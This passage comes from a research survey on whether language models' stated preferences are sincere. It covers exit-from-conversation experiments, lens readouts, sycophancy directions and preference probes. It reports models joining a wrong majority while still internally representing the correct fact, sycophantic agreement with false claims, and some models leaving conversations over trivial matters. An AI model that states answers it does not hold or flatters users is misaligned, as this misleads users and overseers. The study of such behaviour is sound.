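KL = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A fall from 90% to 50% gives 0.51 and a fall from 60% to 20% gives 0.33, although D is 0.4 in both cases. Neither number measures how often a model switched to the opposite principle. For example, a fall from 95% to 55% leaves the stated principle ahead, but a much smaller fall from 55% to 45% puts the opposite principle ahead.

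A large D doesn't necessarily indicate insincerity, because the two questions in some pairs differ in substance. One general question is whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. In the concrete case, the model plays Peter, who has to choose between a very attractive woman and one who earns more. A model can answer that most people put looks first and, without contradiction, have Peter choose the higher earner. In another pair, the general question is whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the concrete cases, an autonomous car can save five pedestrians by hitting one person or, in a variant, two. Someone who accepts sacrificing one person may reasonably hesitate to sacrifice two.

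The example of the nurse and the engineer is closer to a real contradiction, but its answer format creates a problem. Suppose a model has no stereotypes and picks "she" and "he" equally often for both jobs. If only the less stereotypical pronoun counts as following the principle, the model follows it half the time. If it also always endorsed the principle, its D would be 0.5, which is above the average for either model in the study. Adding "they" as an option would let a model that sincerely endorses the principle act on it. When Khan and colleagues offered GPT-4o a "No preference" option, its apparent ranking of countries disappeared, so the available answers can change either side of the comparison. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues cite, is about how the gap depends on the method of asking.

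Gu and colleagues warn that the general question and the concrete case must go into separate sessions, because a model that sees its earlier statement often gives answers consistent with it. But two models in conversation don't get a fresh session before each decision. If one of them says it cares about fairness, that statement stays in the transcript and may well make its later offers fairer. Its choices would then match its words even if it had no such preference before it spoke. One could test for this by deleting the statement from the transcript and having the model make the offer again.

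### Leaving the conversation

The choices so far have all been choices of words, but a model that chooses to leave ends the conversation. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models three ways to leave: calling a tool that ends the conversation, writing a particular string of text, or answering an inserted question about whether they wanted to continue. The researchers took real conversations between people and older ChatGPT models, and had three open models respond to each of the user's messages in turn.

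Depending on the model and the method, the model chose to leave at least once in between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations. The true rates are probably much lower. The earlier replies in these transcripts came from another model, and in separate tests such borrowed replies raised the exit rate up to fourfold, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. They also estimate that the inserted question overstated exits by 22%. Correcting for both lowers the range to 0.06% to 7%.

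Models left conversations when users were abusive or asked for help with something harmful, but also over a forgotten tuna sandwich or after a user pointed out a mistake. In one such case the user was right, and Qwen2.5 7B's stated reason for leaving was that it could no longer trust itself to provide accurate information. Explanations like this are self-reports, with the same weakness as the manager's remarks about his sponsor.

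Leaving is not just another way of refusing. In up to 13% of the real conversations, a model chose to leave although it would have answered the request. (This figure is an approximation, because a model that leaves at once writes no answer to classify. The researchers multiplied the chance of leaving by the chance of a normal answer when no exit was available.)

To compare more models, Ensign and colleagues wrote 1,630 single messages based on these situations, about 90% of them harmful requests. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. Rewording the offer of an exit changed how often models left, but they mostly left in the same kinds of situation. Switching from one method to another substantially changed which messages made a model leave, and moving the inserted question into the system prompt produced yet another pattern.

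So models' decisions to leave a conversation are fairly stable across changes in wording, but not across methods of leaving. Ensign and colleagues note that human preferences also change with the way one asks, and they don't dismiss the models' choices for being inconsistent. That seems right for situations in which a model leaves by every method, but when it leaves only if a question invites it to, the question may be the main reason it leaves.

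In the summer of 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a tool for ending conversations with users, with instructions to use it only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the user, and never when someone may be at risk of suicide. If Claude rarely leaves, it may rarely want to, or it may be following these instructions. Its exits from real conversations therefore reveal less about its preferences than exits in an experiment where it is told neutrally that it can leave.

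A model's decision to leave is even harder to interpret when two models are talking to each other. Models sometimes left when a user claimed to be the assistant. In self-play, the partner's messages arrive in the user slot but sound like an assistant's, so a model might leave because the roles seem confused. It might also leave because the conversation has reached a natural end, which is the more obvious explanation for the two copies of Opus 4 that thanked each other and stopped. Ensign and colleagues suggest letting a model skip a reply without closing the conversation. If the copies skipped messages about consciousness but answered when the subject changed, that would suggest they disliked the subject, whereas if they skipped everything from the seventh turn on, they had probably finished the conversation.

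### Putting a price on a choice

The model gives up nothing by leaving in these experiments, so even a very weak preference is enough to determine its choice. The off-the-record study applies pressure, but only the invented manager stands to lose something, a promotion. One way to measure the strength of a preference is to make the model give up something it has favoured in other tests.

Tasks would work for this because researchers can rank them by the method Mazeika and colleagues used for outcomes. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 on a model's scale, writing a poem scores 1.0, and the model is talking with an abusive user. It can leave at once and do nothing, or stay for ten more messages and then write the poem. If it stays half the time, it dislikes the ten messages about as much as it values writing the poem. With the same variances as in the example of the horse and the kayak, it should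 then stay 69% of the time for a task that scores 1.5 and 31% of the time for one that scores 0.5. If its choices match these predictions, and still do when it acts through a tool instead of answering a question, its dislike of abuse has a definite size on that scale.

Points would be a poor substitute for tasks, because a model that stays for a promised ten points may only be doing what it thinks it is being asked to do, and the experiment would then measure obedience. The researchers would also have to let the model write the poem, since otherwise the poem is only a sentence in the prompt. Even if the dislike is real, the scores for ten abusive messages and a poem might not add up, since Claude Haiku 4.5's scores for single tasks didn't add up when the tasks came in sequence.

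## Testing sincerity inside the model

Behavioural tests compare a model's outputs with each other, and the same output can have several causes. For example, a model that joins a majority may have changed its underlying answer or only the one it states. Researchers who have the model's weights can also examine its internal calculations as it writes, which gives them evidence that doesn't depend on what it says.

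### From activations to words and scores

A model passes every token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. In the first layer, the list encodes little more than which token it belongs to. Later layers add information inferred from the context, and the final list determines the scores for each possible next token.

Nobody can interpret such a list by looking at it, so researchers use a readout, a calculation that turns activations into a score or into words. In an invented example with only two numbers per list, the activations average (4, 1) when a model agrees with a user and (1, 2) when it disagrees. The difference between the averages, (3, −1), is a direction w. The score of a new activation h is

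w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂

An activation of (3, 1) scores 8 and one of (1, 3) scores 0, so the first looks more like agreement. A probe works the same way, except that a program learns the direction from labelled examples.

To get words instead of a score, one can take the activations from a middle layer and apply the step that normally turns the final layer into token scores. This is the logit lens. It works well near the end of the stack and less well earlier, where the model encodes information differently. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference with what they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they measured how small changes in the activations affect the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the effects over a thousand prompts. The averages form a matrix J_ℓ,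 and the lens is

lens(h) = softmax( W · norm(J_ℓ h) )

Here norm rescales the numbers, W converts them into token scores as the model usually does, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words that this activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

For example, the answer to "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" depends on an animal the prompt doesn't name. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that stands for "spider" with the part that stands for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden step like this, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in Claude Haiku 4.5.

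The swap is necessary because a model may not use every concept a readout detects. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then reported that the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens detected "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, yet the word affected only some of them. An empty readout isn't conclusive either, since the lens can only detect concepts whose names are single tokens.

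### What remains when a model gives in

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used the Jacobian lens on models that join a wrong majority. They illustrate the method with a statement about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is. To complete the statement with "Madrid", a model needs the intermediate fact that the church is in Spain.

1. The model completes the statement alone. Only statements that it completes correctly go on to the next step.
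2. Three scripted peers all complete it with "Rome". Nobody mentions Spain or Italy.
3. A moderator asks the model to complete the statement again, with its first answer still in the transcript.
4. Just before the model answers, the lens ranks every token in its vocabulary, which has at least 128,000. The researchers check whether "Spain" is among the top 100.
5. They repeat the check for a control country that has nothing to do with the conversation, and subtract:

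readout = rate for the original fact − rate for the control

A readout of 1 would mean that Spain always appears and the control never does. Ni and Zou averaged the readout over layers they fixed for each model before testing it. The table also includes a second version, in which "(answer submitted)" replaces the model's first answer. The readouts cover only the cases where the model gave in.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Readout | Gave in, first answer hidden | Readout |
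|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

When the models could see their first answer, three of the four still clearly represented the original fact while stating the majority's answer. They could have inferred Spain from "Madrid", but the second version ruled this out by hiding the first answer. All four models represented the fact in that version, so they can derive it from the question alone.

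Hiding the answer also changed how often the models gave in, most of all in Qwen3.5-4B. Seeing its own earlier answer seems to make that model less likely to give in, much as having already given a verdict did for GPT-4.1 in the Reddit disputes. Llama, by contrast, gave in less often when its answer was hidden.

The Sagrada Família example makes the method easy to follow but isn't typical of the results. In three of the models, no agent gave in on questions about capitals when its peers only stated a wrong answer. Agents gave in on other questions, such as which country a person's birthplace is in, where the models may have been less confident. The highest readout, 0.85, is based on only 54 answers.

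On average, the models that gave in also represented the fact behind the peers' answer, the equivalent of Italy. They usually represented the original fact only weakly. If it has to be among the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100, the readout falls to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others. These results therefore don't establish that the models secretly stood by their first answer.

Still, the readout doesn't depend only on the question. In a control, a coordinator ordered every agent to state the wrong answer whatever it believed. The question was the same, but the readout was 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 for the other models. A model that follows an order may not work out its own answer. The ordered models had low readouts without having been persuaded of anything, so a low readout such as Llama's 0.03 is not evidence that the agents sincerely changed their minds.

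Ni and Zou tested whether the original fact could still affect the answer by adding its direction to the activations of models that had given in. At the best strength, the original answer became the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated fact. Adding the original fact's direction had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. Adding the direction of the original answer itself worked in all four models, so the method can change their answers. But Ni and Zou chose the best strength after seeing the results, and for Qwen3.6-27B the confidence intervals for the original and unrelated facts meet.

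Ni and Zou first tried to read the agent's answer directly, as a multiple-choice letter. To check this readout, they had a coordinator tell the agents to report a letter other than their own answer. In 1,000 cases, the readout never ranked the agent's own letter first. They therefore switched to reading intermediate facts, which makes the method hard to apply to preferences. Someone can prefer one hotel room to another without first working out any particular fact, so there may be no intermediate fact to look for. The models are also fairly small, and each recalled only 3% to 9% of the available facts reliably enough to be tested on them.

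Even on factual questions, the hidden answers were no more accurate than the stated ones. The researchers let three copies of a model debate freely and compared the most common stated answer with the most common answer according to the lens. After one round, the stated answers were at least as accurate in every model, for example 76% against 71% in Qwen3.5-4B.

### Whether giving way looks different from agreeing

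A model may repeat a user's claim out of sycophancy or because the claim matches its own answer. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for a difference between these cases in the model's activations. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the model answers correctly when asked neutrally. They counted it as sycophantic agreement if the model agreed with a user who claimed that 18 − 12 is 5, and as genuine agreement if it agreed with a user who claimed 6. They also studied exaggerated praise of the user, such as "You are brilliant".

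For each behaviour, they subtracted the average activation without it from the average with it, as in the example with two numbers. They then compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers, so those layers represented only that the model was agreeing. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. Praise had a nearly separate direction throughout.

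The researchers then steered the models, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes:

h′ = h + αw

Steering along the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points in Qwen3-30B, 10.4 in Qwen3-4B and 7.1 in Llama 3.1 8B. The other two behaviours changed by an average of 1.5 points or less. So sycophantic agreement and agreement with correct claims don't come from a single habit of agreeing, and one could in principle reduce sycophantic agreement without making a model disagree with correct claims.

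The separation between the two directions was less clear in longer conversations where the user keeps pressing a false assumption. Steering Qwen3-30B along the sycophantic direction made it give way 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction. But the number of times it changed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 for the sycophantic direction and 0.10 for the genuine one. These conversations resemble a debate between two models more than a single arithmetic question does.

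Vennemeyer and colleagues also define the two kinds of agreement partly by whether the answer is true, so the sycophantic direction may partly represent that the answer is false. They leave open how this direction relates to honesty and deception. A detector based on such examples might miss a model that gives in during a negotiation or a discussion of values, where no answer is false.

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this by training probes on either factual or opinion sycophancy and applying them to the other kind. In the factual conversations, the assistant has corrected a false claim and the user pushes back. In the opinion conversations, the assistant has taken a neutral stance and the user presses it to agree. The table gives the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen sycophantic reply above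 a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

A single probe works fairly well for both facts and opinions in Gemma, but in Llama a probe trained on facts works poorly on opinions. Steering gave similar results. Llama 3.1 8B is also one of the models in which Vennemeyer and colleagues separated the two kinds of agreement, so their result may not extend to opinions even within that model. Baez and colleagues start from a neutral assistant, so their test doesn't cover a model that gives up a preference it has already expressed.

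### Directions for characters

Researchers have found directions for whole characters as well as for single behaviours. Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted "persona vectors", which are directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy, and used them to predict and steer models' behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* links the default character to its own direction and describes a model's position along it as "somewhat fragile". People can deliberately use prompts to push the model away from the assistant end, and some ordinary conversations do so unintentionally.

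This position could help show why a model that plays a customer slips out of its role. If the partner sounds nothing like an assistant, as with the curt private seller, a model that copies its partner should move away from the assistant end, while a model that returns to its default should move closer to it. Measuring the position before every message would also show whether the role weakens gradually or ends abruptly when the deal closes.

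The default character seems to leave traces even while a model plays someone else. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play 40 characters, from a demon to a poet, and applied the lens at the marker that opens its reply. The words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly there, but not when the model answered as Claude or in the base model before post-training. If the same words appeared while a model was playing the manager on the promotion committee, that would support the view that the manager's two-facedness is acting. We still couldn't infer from them which candidate the model itself would promote, because they relate to the speaker's identity rather than its preferences.

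### A signal for what the model favours

Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues comes closer to testing a preference. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no generally accepted answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the option it had rejected. Right after this forced choice, the lens showed the word "BUT" much more strongly than when the reply began with the preferred option or a factual error. Yet the model went on to argue for the rejected option in 88% of cases, whereas it argued for factual errors and similar mistakes only 3% of the time. To a partner who read only the text, the model would have appeared to argue willingly for the option it had rejected. However, the readout doesn't show that "BUT" affected what the model wrote.

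Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a signal that also affects choices. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and gave each task a utility with Mazeika and colleagues' method. They then trained a probe to predict the utility from the activations x after the model has read a single task:

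predicted utility = w · x + b

On tasks the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. Its predictions stayed accurate for topics left out of the training (0.83 and 0.87), and it did better than a similar probe given only a separate program's description of the text. These results suggest that the probe learned more than which topics the models prefer.

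The signal also changed when the model's preferences did. Adding "you adore cheese" to the prompt raised the scores of tasks about cheese, matching the change in the model's choices. Under the default character, Gemma's probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones on the same topics. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points above harmless ones, a reversal that did not appear in the probe based only on the text.

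To test whether the signal affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time when they subtracted the direction from its tokens and about 99% of the time when they added it. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. The direction came from the default character, but it also changed choices under six other characters, where the average rate rose from about 5% to about 95%.

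Predictions carried over less well than steering. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the default character's, yet the default character's probe predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. The change of sign means the probe wasn't just reproducing the default character's preferences. But a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variance in the evil character's utilities.

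### When an internal state counts as a preference

An internal state can reasonably be called a preference if it predicts choices other than the ones used to find it, if altering it changes the choices it predicts, and if it persists across roles. The two models that Gilg and colleagues tested differ in how well they meet these conditions.

| Condition | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
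| Predicts choices about new tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Changes choices when altered | Yes, strongly | No comparable effect with the methods tried |
| Carries over to other characters | Partly, for characters set by a prompt | Almost no carry-over to a sadistic character created by further training |

Qwen may lack such a signal, or it may use one that this kind of steering can't affect. The two models also differ in size and design. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model might have to fit the preferences of many characters into the same space. If so, the sharing found in Gemma would not be typical of larger models.

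A test of sincerity also has to specify whether the readout or the preferences must persist across roles. Suppose a model's readout gives 2 for writing a poem and −2 for writing an insult. When the model plays a villain, the same readout gives −1 for the poem and 1 for the insult, and the model chooses accordingly. The readout works in both roles, but the preference for poems has disappeared. This is roughly what happened in Gemma. The model seems to represent what the current character favours in a common way across roles, without favouring the same things in every role. Gilg and colleagues looked for underlying preferences that all the characters share and found no clear sign of them.

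The signal might also represent something broader than preference. It separates true statements from false ones quite well, so it could represent approval in general, including approval of an answer as correct. Or it could represent what the prompt tells the character to do. Gilg and colleagues argue against the second possibility, because steering with the signal can make a model choose a task that goes against its character's instructions. This shows that steering can override the instructions, but not that the signal represents anything other than the instructions when there is no steering.

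An evil character is a severe test of persistence, because the prompt gives the model a reason to change its choices. Roles unrelated to the options would be a fairer test. For example, a model could choose between two summaries of a report as itself, as a gardener and as a bus driver. If the signal ranked the summaries in the same order each time, and steering it changed the choice each time, the preference would not depend on any of the three characters. Researchers could then add a partner who argues for the other summary, to see whether the signal changes too or only the model's stated preference.
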